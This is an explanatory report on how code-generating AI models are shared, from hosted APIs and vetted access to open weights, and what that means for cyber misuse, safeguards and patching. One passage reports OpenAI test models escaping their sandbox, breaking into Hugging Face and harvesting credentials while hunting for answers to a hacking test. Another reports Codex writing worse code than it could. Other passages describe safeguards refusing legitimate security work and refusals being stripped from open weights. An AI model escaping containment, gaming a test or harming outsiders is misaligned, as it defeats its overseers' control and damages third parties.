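# How code-generating AI models are shared: open weights, restricted access and retraining from scratch

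## What can be shared when a code model is released

A code model is a large language model that writes, completes or repairs software. Some developers train such models on source code alone, others on both code and ordinary text. They feed the model an enormous amount of this material in small fragments, called tokens, and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking its developer.

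Once training is over, the developer has to decide what to hand out and to whom. The word "release" makes this sound like a single yes or no, but a model comes in parts, and a developer can share or keep most of them separately:

- Outputs, meaning the code the model writes in reply to a request. A user can receive these without ever touching the model itself.
- Fine-tuning access, which lets a customer train the model further on the customer's own examples while it stays on the developer's machines.
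- The weights.
- Inference code, the program that loads the weights and produces output. Without it the weights are just a very large file of numbers.
- Training code: the scripts that cleaned the data and ran the training, with all their settings.
- Training data, which for a code model includes a great many public software repositories.
- Documentation of how the developer built and tested the model, and where it fails.

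Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023), in *StarCoder*, described a release that covered nearly the whole list. StarCoder is a code model with 15.5 billion weights from BigCode, an open collaboration of more than 600 people. BigCode published the weights, the 6.4-terabyte collection of source code from which it drew the training data, and a tool for checking whether a piece of output copies a file in that collection. DeepMind made a stranger choice with AlphaCode, a model for programming contests that it announced in February 2022. It published the contest problems it had used for training and testing, as *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) records, and kept the model. Ten months later outsiders still had no way to use AlphaCode, "as an API or otherwise", according to *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022). (An API, or application programming interface,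 is a channel through which one program sends requests to another.)

### From fully closed to fully open

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the usual combinations into seven steps, with examples from all kinds of AI. The table below uses the same steps, with some labels reworded, and gives a code model as an example of each.

| Step | What an outsider can do | Code model |
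|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | AlphaCode (DeepMind) |
| Application only | Use the model inside a particular product | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) |
| API | Send requests from other software | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further, without receiving the weights | Codestral (Mistral) |
| Open-weight | Download, run and modify the model | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) |
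| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study and repeat the training, within the limits of a licence | StarCoder (BigCode) |
| Fully open | The same, for any purpose | CrystalCoder (LLM360) |

From the application to the fine-tuning API, all three arrangements are forms of hosted access, in which the developer runs the model and keeps the weights. The most important distinction is between hosted access and arrangements that give the weights to others.

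One model can be offered at several steps at once. Z.ai, a Chinese company, gives away the weights of GLM-5.2 and also sells API access to it, at $1.40 per million input tokens according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A closed product can also be built from published weights, which remain published. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, offers Composer 2.5 only through its own products, but it started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer*, the further training accounted for 85% of the total compute.

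Customers who want to change a model's behaviour by training it now have fewer ways to do so without downloading its weights. Mistral's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* still lists Codestral among the models that customers can tune, but carries a notice that the company no longer actively supports the feature. OpenAI is shutting down its self-service fine-tuning.

The seven steps do not cover who gets access. When Anthropic introduced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it gave access only to "a small group of organizations". Vetted access of this kind is hosted access limited to approved users, and the table has no row for it.

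### Open-weight and open-source

People often call GLM-5.2 and models like it "open source". The term comes from software, where it has a stricter meaning. Anyone may use, study, change and share an open-source program for any purpose, and they receive the source code, the form in which a programmer would edit it. It is much less clear what the editable form of a model is, because a model may consist of 15 billion numbers, which nobody edits by hand.

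The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation behind the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under this definition, a developer must grant the same four freedoms and supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and "data information". The developer can meet this last requirement without releasing the data, by describing it in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

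Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four kinds of data, each with its own requirement. The developer must share data that anyone may legally copy and pass on. It must say where to find public data that is not free to redistribute, and where to get data sold by third parties. If it cannot share data at all, as with personal records, it must describe in detail what the data is and how it was collected, filtered and labelled. A code model could easily draw on more than one kind. Permissively licensed repositories would belong to the first. The sessions of paying users, which Cursor uses as a training signal for Composer, would probably count as unshareable.

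GLM-5.2 and StarCoder both fail to meet the standard. GLM-5.2 fails because Z.ai has not disclosed the training data, though it published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. StarCoder fails because its licence forbids certain uses, and the standard does not allow even one such restriction, though BigCode did disclose the training data. OSI's volunteers thought that its successor, StarCoder2, would probably pass under different legal terms. CrystalCoder and four other models did pass, though OSI says these results are not certifications.

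Critics thought the definition demanded too little of developers. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) argued that training data is a neural network's source code because the data programs it, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. OSI replied that researchers who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data, and that requiring all of the data would limit open-source AI to the small niche of models that can be trained on open data, excluding hospitals, for example.

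Who is right depends on the change someone wants to make. A company that wants a code model to follow its house style needs the weights and some training code. If it wants a model that has never seen code under a particular licence, it has to remove that code and retrain, which requires the data or a very good description of it. A researcher checking whether the answers to a test were in the training set needs the same. The hospital argument also seems weaker for code than for medicine. BigCode showed in 2023 that a useful code model can be trained on data its makers are free to publish, although developers did not yet rely so heavily on user sessions and other private material.

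OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British body that promotes open technology, counts only 25 organisations that have endorsed OSI's definition, and notes that G7 ministers still called the meaning of both "open weight" and "open source AI" disputed in 2026. A rival Open Weights Definition from 2025 guarantees only the freedoms to use and share. Other groups score each part of a release separately instead of classing the whole release as open or not. The European Open Source AI Index does this for 123 models, with 14 components each. Separate scores are probably more useful than a label to anyone choosing a model, because in practice it matters which parts are available and on what terms.

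### Publishing weights is a one-way step

A company that hosts a model can expand access, restrict it or shut the model down. OpenAI, for example, is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. According to OpenAI, it stopped accepting new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it cut off organisations that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new jobs. On 1 April 2027 it will shut down GPT-5.3-Codex, including any versions that customers have fine-tuned.

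Access can also be withdrawn overnight. On 12 June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to US citizens, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide. According to OpenUK, some American companies had access again on 24 June, and on 30 June the government lifted the order except for China. A model can be withdrawn from everyone and restored eighteen days later only if a single company controls every running copy.

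Nobody has that control over published weights. GitHub and Hugging Face, the sites where most people look for models, can take a file down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual misusers, but someone determined will find a copy that another user stored or posted elsewhere. A hosting company can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 analysis from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists what a developer permanently gives up: spotting and disrupting misuse, improving the safeguards as weaknesses emerge, choosing the users, and withdrawing the model.

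A developer that has published the weights of one model can still withhold those of the next. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, which remain available to everyone, but kept its newest flagship, from the 3.7 generation, on its own servers. Weights can also become public without the developer intending it. Meta shared its first Llama model in 2023 under a research-only licence, and the weights leaked within a week.

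Users often want this permanence. According to AISI, one benefit of open weights is that they give people a dependable base that no provider can alter or retire. A team that built its tools on GPT-5.3-Codex has to switch to another model by April, while a team using StarCoder can keep running it as long as it has the hardware.

A permanent release is not necessarily dangerous. StarCoder's weights cannot be recalled, but a 2023 model of that size probably offers an attacker very little by now. Permanence becomes a serious concern when a model can do real damage, or when nobody yet knows whether it can. In the second case, there is an obvious argument for starting with hosted access, because the developer can publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. The drawback is that everyone who needs the weights for research or private use has to wait.

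### How code models differ from other models

All of this applies to language models in general. Code models have three peculiarities that change the stakes.

A computer can check a model's code immediately by running it, whereas a lawyer has to review a legal memo. Programmers constantly rely on this in what Cursor calls a "write, run, and fix loop". People who train the models rely on it too, because a passed test can serve as a reward without a human grader. But wrong programs can pass weak tests. In the contest datasets that existed before AlphaCode, this happened at a rate of 30 to 60%, which DeepMind reduced to 4% by generating additional tests. Attackers get equally quick feedback when they run an exploit, which is working code that uses a software flaw against the software's owner. Z.ai trained its later model GLM-5.3 partly by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments,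 according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In principle, anyone with a code model's weights and enough computing power can do more training of this kind.

Licences also affect whether a developer releases its training data. Public source code usually has a licence that sets terms for reuse, such as crediting the author or keeping the same licence on any modified version. By 2022, a lawsuit over GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had already raised the question of whether those terms apply to a model trained on the code and to what the model writes. A developer that publishes its training data lets every author whose code is in it check what was used. BigCode could take that risk because it had used only permissively licensed repositories.

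Both defenders and attackers need to find security flaws, the former to repair them and the latter to break in. Anthropic reports that the latest models have sharply reduced the cost and expertise needed to find and exploit such flaws, and that some of the flaws Mythos Preview found had survived decades of human review. Defenders have already benefited. Bengio and colleagues cite Big Sleep, a Google agent that reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in 2025. They also warn that such tools may help attackers, and cannot say which side gains more. A request to find the bug in a file reads much the same from a maintainer as from an attacker, and a developer that trained the skill away would take it from both. Much of the argument over release is therefore about who gets access and how early.

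### Timeline

OpenAI introduced Codex in 2021. PolyCoder appeared in 2022, and StarCoder and Meta's Code Llama in 2023. Anthropic's *System Card* for Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026.

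## Access through a hosted service

GitHub Copilot, which works inside a code editor, is a convenient example of hosted access because GitHub and its parent company, Microsoft, have described most of what happens between a request and its answer. A programmer might ask Copilot to fix the function that logs customers in to a website.

### The path of a request

The programmer must first open an account and accept terms of use, which the host can later cite as grounds for closing the account. GitHub explains that when the programmer types a question, Copilot combines it with context from the project to build a prompt. The prompt can therefore contain much more of their company's code than the programmer typed.

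The prompt then goes to a proxy, a server between customers and the model. There, according to Microsoft (2025), the service may clean up the text, check it for compliance and limit how many requests a user can send. The proxy forwards the prompt to the model, and the answer goes through more checks on its way back. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot user prompt process flow* describes a filter for offensive content, an optional comparison with public code, and a check for common weaknesses such as SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a web form.

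Those filters mostly protect the customer from bad output, but a host can also filter for misuse at the same points. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that, on its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for help with things like ransomware.

GitHub charges different rates for different models, with a promotional multiplier of 7.5 for GPT-5.5. It also has a zero-retention agreement with OpenAI, so OpenAI does not store the data GitHub sends it. This helps keep customers' data confidential, but a host that stores nothing has much less evidence if it later suspects an account of preparing an attack.

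### Controls that depend on keeping the weights

Some of these controls could still work after the developer publishes the weights. A model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them on someone else's computer, at least until that person retrains it. Anyone can also put a filter in front of their own copy, though a person who means harm won't. Monitoring, bans, compulsory filter updates and withdrawal work only if every request has to pass through machines the developer controls.

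Anthropic's investigators use most of these controls together. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, they find suspicious activity through detection tools, outside partners and public sources. They then work out what the user was doing and, where they can, identify them. They ban the accounts and use what they learn to strengthen the safeguards. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic then updated its classifiers, which flag dangerous requests, to catch what the riskiest of those users had been doing.

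A ban has force only because the user cannot get the same model elsewhere, though they can try to open another account.

### Codex

Codex, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, was the first major hosted code model. (OpenAI has since reused the name for a programming agent and for newer models such as GPT-5.3-Codex.) *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI took GPT language models with up to 12 billion weights and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python code from public GitHub repositories.

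OpenAI's researchers created HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, to test Codex. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, and so probably the training data, already contained solutions to many existing problems. Each problem comes with several tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. The 12-billion-weight Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model, solved none, and GPT-J, an open-weight model half the size of Codex, solved 11.4%.

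Codex solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. To estimate figures like these, the researchers generated n = 200 programs for each problem and counted the number c that passed. The chance that a random draw of k of these programs includes at least one correct one is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The increase suggests that a cap on requests limits what users can achieve with the model, as well as saving the host money. Someone who can make 100 attempts and test every answer has, in effect, a much better model than someone who gets one attempt.

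Chen and colleagues also went through the ways in which Codex might do harm:

- Users, especially novices, may trust code that looks right and isn't.
- The model may be able to do what the user wants and still not do it, which the researchers call misalignment. When a prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even with an instruction to write correct code. The gap grew with the size of the model.
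- It can produce racist comments, and code whose structure reflects stereotypes about gender or race.
- It may affect programmers' jobs. It also imports some software packages more often than others, which could favour their authors.
- It can write insecure code, repeat sensitive data from its training set, or help criminals write malware. Attackers might also plant bad code in public repositories to influence what a model learns.
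- Training and running it take a lot of energy.
- It raises legal questions about training on public code, although fewer than 0.1% of its outputs appeared to match code in the training data.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 paper that introduced Codex, reports that in tests the model did not "materially lower the barrier to entry" for malware development, but predicts that more powerful models will change that. For a model offered as a service, it suggests reviewing users, restricting what the model may do, monitoring use and setting rate limits. The paper says that monitoring and rate limits could manage the threat in the near term but might not keep pace as models improve.

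The misuse argument for keeping Codex on OpenAI's servers was rather weak in 2021, by its developers' own assessment, and applied instead to later models. The commercial argument was stronger, since GitHub had a product to build. In June 2021 GitHub announced Copilot, which ran on a separate production version of Codex, and it began selling subscriptions a year later. Other developers could use Codex through an API, which The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* describes as a free, limited beta.

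Researchers used the beta heavily, but it only let them send prompts and study the answers. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) compared Codex with other models in various programming languages, but they could not find out why it did well or badly because OpenAI had left many questions about its design and data unanswered.

### Three days' notice

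On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut Codex down that Thursday. In *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, the developer Simon Willison wrote that this looked like a major strategic mistake. He added that people had been using the model for many things besides code, and that three days' notice was making them less confident about building on OpenAI just as competitors were appearing.

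The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan searched for computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract and found 96. In *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, published in AI Snake Oil, they explained that nobody would be able to repeat those experiments without the model. Small changes in a model can have large effects on its results, so a later researcher who gets a different answer from a newer model cannot tell whether the original paper was wrong or the models differ.

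The count of 96 is rough because some of those papers may only have discussed Codex, while others left out of the count will have used it without mentioning it in the abstract. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the true number was higher. The published scores and any saved outputs survived the shutdown, but a reader who doubted a result could no longer rerun the experiment, which is the main way to check work about how a model behaves.

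OpenAI partly gave way and promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers. Its reply on Twitter, as reported by The Decoder, said "We didn't realize how much people liked this model". Researchers had to apply through a form, and AI Snake Oil complained that it was unclear who would count as a researcher, how long approval would take or how many people would be accepted. Access would last only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI recommended that everyone else move to GPT-3.5, which was worse than Codex in some settings.

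Customers now get more warning. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, including Codex ones, unless safety or compliance requires faster removal. Withdrawals have become routine, and their dates can depend on how a customer accesses the model. According to the timeline in *The Codex Model Sunset* (Vaughan, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex was removed from OpenAI's own programming tool on 14 April 2026 for people who signed in with a ChatGPT account. Copilot was to drop it on 5 June, and the shutdown of older Codex models in the API was set for 23 July.

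Three months' notice is enough for many companies to move a product to another model, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to repeat a 2026 experiment in 2028. A government order can also override any notice period, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

### Confidential code and refused requests

Users also have to send their code to the provider. A zero-retention agreement reduces the risk, but the code still leaves their own systems, which is unacceptable for some work. Paolo Stagno is technical director of Crowdfense, a company that deals in software vulnerabilities. He explains in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, that its staff use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions) but search for vulnerabilities and write exploits on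 local systems. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and if it leaks early, criminals can use it before a fix exists.

Hosted services can also refuse legitimate requests. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for easy security improvements to a project. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer could apply for an exemption from the safeguards, but this takes several business days, requires an identity document and means giving up any data-retention exemption. A company that wants fewer refusals may therefore have to accept less confidentiality. The engineer is angriest that criminals can avoid this process by using open-weight models with the refusals removed.

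This is one person's experience, but security professionals report the same problem. Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, that restrictive models slow teams down while they are responding to an attack. Researchers told InternetUA that even after a host has verified them, the same request may get a full answer, a cut-down answer or a refusal on different days. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, points out that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. A filter that blocks exploits will therefore also block a good deal of ordinary repair work.

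### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which distributes many open-weight models, had this problem after a break-in. An AI agent had used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what followed.

The company's staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and they first tried leading models behind commercial APIs. This meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands and exploits, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, running it on the company's own infrastructure, and did in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

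At that point Hugging Face did not know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that they were its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models had been working in a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) explains that they were looking for answers to a hacking test and had inferred that Hugging Face's datasets might contain them. Forlini also identifies the hosted models that had failed the defenders as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work".

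The attack came from a developer's own test, so the usual controls on customers did not help. Keeping the weights private stops strangers from running a model, but the developer may still run it unsafely.

Hugging Face has an interest in showing that open-weight models are useful, but its conclusion was modest. It advised defenders to choose a capable model and have it ready on their own machines before an incident, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". An exemption might have solved the problem if the company had obtained one in advance. Applying during the attack would probably have taken too long, since the attack ran from a Thursday to the following Monday and, by techtipsy's account, approval takes several business days.

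It is less clear how many other companies could follow the advice, since they would need the hardware and someone who knows how to use it. One commenter under Hugging Face's post wrote that four "sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers, were enough to run GLM-5.2 for this kind of analysis. That would be feasible for a medium-sized firm, though probably not for a shop with one part-time administrator.

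### Why developers host anyway

The obvious reason to offer a model only through a hosted service is money. The host can charge for every request, and nobody else can sell access without its agreement. Z.ai can't prevent others from selling access to GLM-5.2, because the MIT licence lets any company with enough hardware offer the model. But hosting is expensive. OpenAI ran the Codex beta for more than a year without charging for it, which probably made the company less likely to keep the model available.

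A host can also correct its mistakes. Forlini reports that after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype involved, and cut off its own researchers' access to it. Hugging Face passed its complaint to the providers concerned, who can loosen a filter for everyone if they decide it is too strict.

There is decent evidence that hosted safeguards stop some misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts, probably belonging to Russian-speaking criminal groups, that were using ChatGPT to develop tools for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. ChatGPT had blocked direct requests for malware from Russian-language operators, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues analysed, 560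 had used Anthropic's models to develop malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code. Anthropic could hardly have found and closed so many accounts without monitoring. But attackers do sometimes get around the safeguards.

None of these figures measures how much harm the safeguards prevented. A user has usually had some help before being banned, and the companies are reporting on their own work. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. This may be because attackers were getting more out of the models or because Anthropic was getting better at spotting serious attackers.

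Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more encouraging. All but one of the operations it describes from December 2025 to August 2026 used Claude models weaker than Fable and Mythos, the company's most capable. The exception was a case of distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos for the absence of reported cyberattacks using them. That may be right, but Fable 5 only came out in June 2026, and Anthropic chose which cases to publish and could only describe misuse it had noticed.

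OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company sees only the requests that reach its own servers, so even a host that monitored them perfectly would miss any stage carried out elsewhere.

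## Access for vetted users only, and the time it buys

Vetted access lets a developer loosen safeguards for a security team without loosening them for everyone. Developers also argue that it gives defenders time to repair software with a powerful model before anyone can download an equally powerful one and attack with it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced a good deal of evidence on whether this works.

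### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a general-purpose model that is better than all but the best humans at finding and exploiting software flaws because of its skill at coding and reasoning. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. It found another in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

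Anthropic held the model back because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model first.

Eleven outside organisations joined at the start: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and were to share as much of what they learned as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

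In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements before getting access, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

According to Anthropic's update of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and its engineers' improved methods of steering them and filtering out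 noise, so access to Mythos Preview does not explain the whole increase.

### Daybreak, and the split between Fable and Mythos

OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, accepts individuals as well as organisations. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's ordinary leading models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work.

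One of OpenAI's own tests suggests why it needed the second tier. OpenAI asked its models for things like chained exploits and ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with the filters on and only 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red version, completed 95.0%. In return for access, OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their work, restricts what they may use the models for and makes them sign legal statements. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to steal.

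On 5 November OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, initially for selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits the researcher sets. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, against 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same tools. The model also found 81 new high-severity flaws in Firefox. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability Critical on its own risk scale, up from High for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

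Anthropic has moved towards offering one model in two forms. ForkLog (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched in June, had the same base, but Mythos 5 lacked some of the usual restrictions. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the next version of Fable declined high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passed them to an Opus model. Anthropic kept this arrangement when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

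Ordinary customers gain a lot from this, since they get the full coding ability that Anthropic withheld from them in April. But a user who defeats Fable's safeguards has, in effect, obtained Mythos. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release at this level, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. It released Fable 5 within ten days. Either the last stage of work on the safeguards went very fast or Anthropic settled for somewhat less than it had wanted.

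Glasswing is now part of a wider scheme. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's strongest models, and existing Glasswing members move to the level called Specialized Access. The White House also has some influence over who is admitted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations after government approval.

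### The head-start argument

The case for all this rests on three premises:

1. Defenders get the ability before attackers do.
2. They use the interval to repair software.
3. The repairs reach users before attackers catch up.

The argument holds even if some flaws remain at the deadline, because each repair that reaches a user in time does some good. But if any premise is badly wrong, most of the benefit disappears.

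The first is largely true of Mythos Preview. Defenders started before the public announcement. According to a copy of Anthropic's disclosure page (2026), the company began scanning open-source software with an early version in February. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the partners' access to late March.

It is less clear how much of a lead this gave them, because OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, and ordinary customers could use it. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* compares published scores and finds the two models essentially tied on hacking tests, with Mythos Preview at most a few weeks ahead of the recent trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead.

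The two analyses probably differ because Epoch AI's benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a full exploit, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 40.7%. Glasswing's partners therefore had a real lead in building exploits, but perhaps none in the other skills. CAISI switched off the filters around the closed models before testing, so a criminal with an ordinary GPT-5.5 account would have had less help from the model than these scores suggest.

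Attackers do not need the best model to do harm, though. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that the open-weight model matters more because criminals can run it privately and use it to manage teams of hacking agents through each stage of a break-in. This is a good reason not to judge the danger by the strongest closed model alone, but it doesn't refute the first premise, which concerns abilities that attackers do not yet have.

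### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The second premise holds best when an organisation repairs its own code. Mozilla fixed the flaws it found in Firefox, and Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general sale. Repairs to open-source software have been much slower, because the people who find a flaw must first convince a maintainer, often a volunteer, that it is real.

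Anthropic pays outside security firms to check what its models find in open-source code, then reports the findings to the maintainers and publishes running totals. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a copy that Coopersmith (2026) posted to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from Anthropic's current page (Anthropic, 2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
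|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

So the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled. These figures somewhat overstate the backlog. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the November reports without an outside check, and some will be false alarms. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it and decide others are not worth fixing. But outside firms had reviewed the other 1,862 reports, and even if every known patch fixed a flaw in that group, about two-thirds of those flaws would still have no known patch.

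Finding more flaws would not help much here. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376. They confirmed 94% of those as real, so most of the others are probably real too, unless the firms reviewed the most convincing ones first. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

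Outsiders can check only part of this. In June VulnCheck, a security company, pointed out that the page had shown just 27 fixed flaws in the almost three weeks since its launch, although Anthropic had counted 88 security advisories. Flaws are normally kept secret until a fix exists. For each undisclosed flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details, so that anyone can later confirm that the company did not change the record. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell between October and November because the company had found many duplicates and stopped counting them.

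OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports much larger numbers for Codex Security, the company's tool for scanning and repairing code. It says that between March and June reviewers marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, and automatic checks judged over 500,000 more to be fixed. The numbers cover all kinds of findings in customers' code, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's figures for open-source flaws. But they do suggest that organisations can repair code very quickly when they control it and the tool writes the patch.

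### A published fix can help an attacker

A patch protects only the people who install it. It also reveals where the flaw was, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Attackers have long made such comparisons, but it used to take a skilled person a lot of time.

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* tested how much of that work a model can do. (An N-day is a flaw that is already public but that some users have not yet patched.) Given 18 recent Firefox security patches, Mythos Preview built 8 exploits that could run an attacker's code. Given 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code, it built 8 complete attacks that gave a restricted user full control of the machine. Anthropic's publicly available models could also build some exploits when researchers turned the safeguards off. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight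 model, has since built exploits from Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

This makes the third premise the weakest. An attacker who waits for patches doesn't need a model that can find flaws, only one that can exploit a flaw somebody else has found. Each time a patch is released, defenders have to install it before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. Firefox can update itself on most people's computers within days, but a hospital may have to test an update against old equipment first. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

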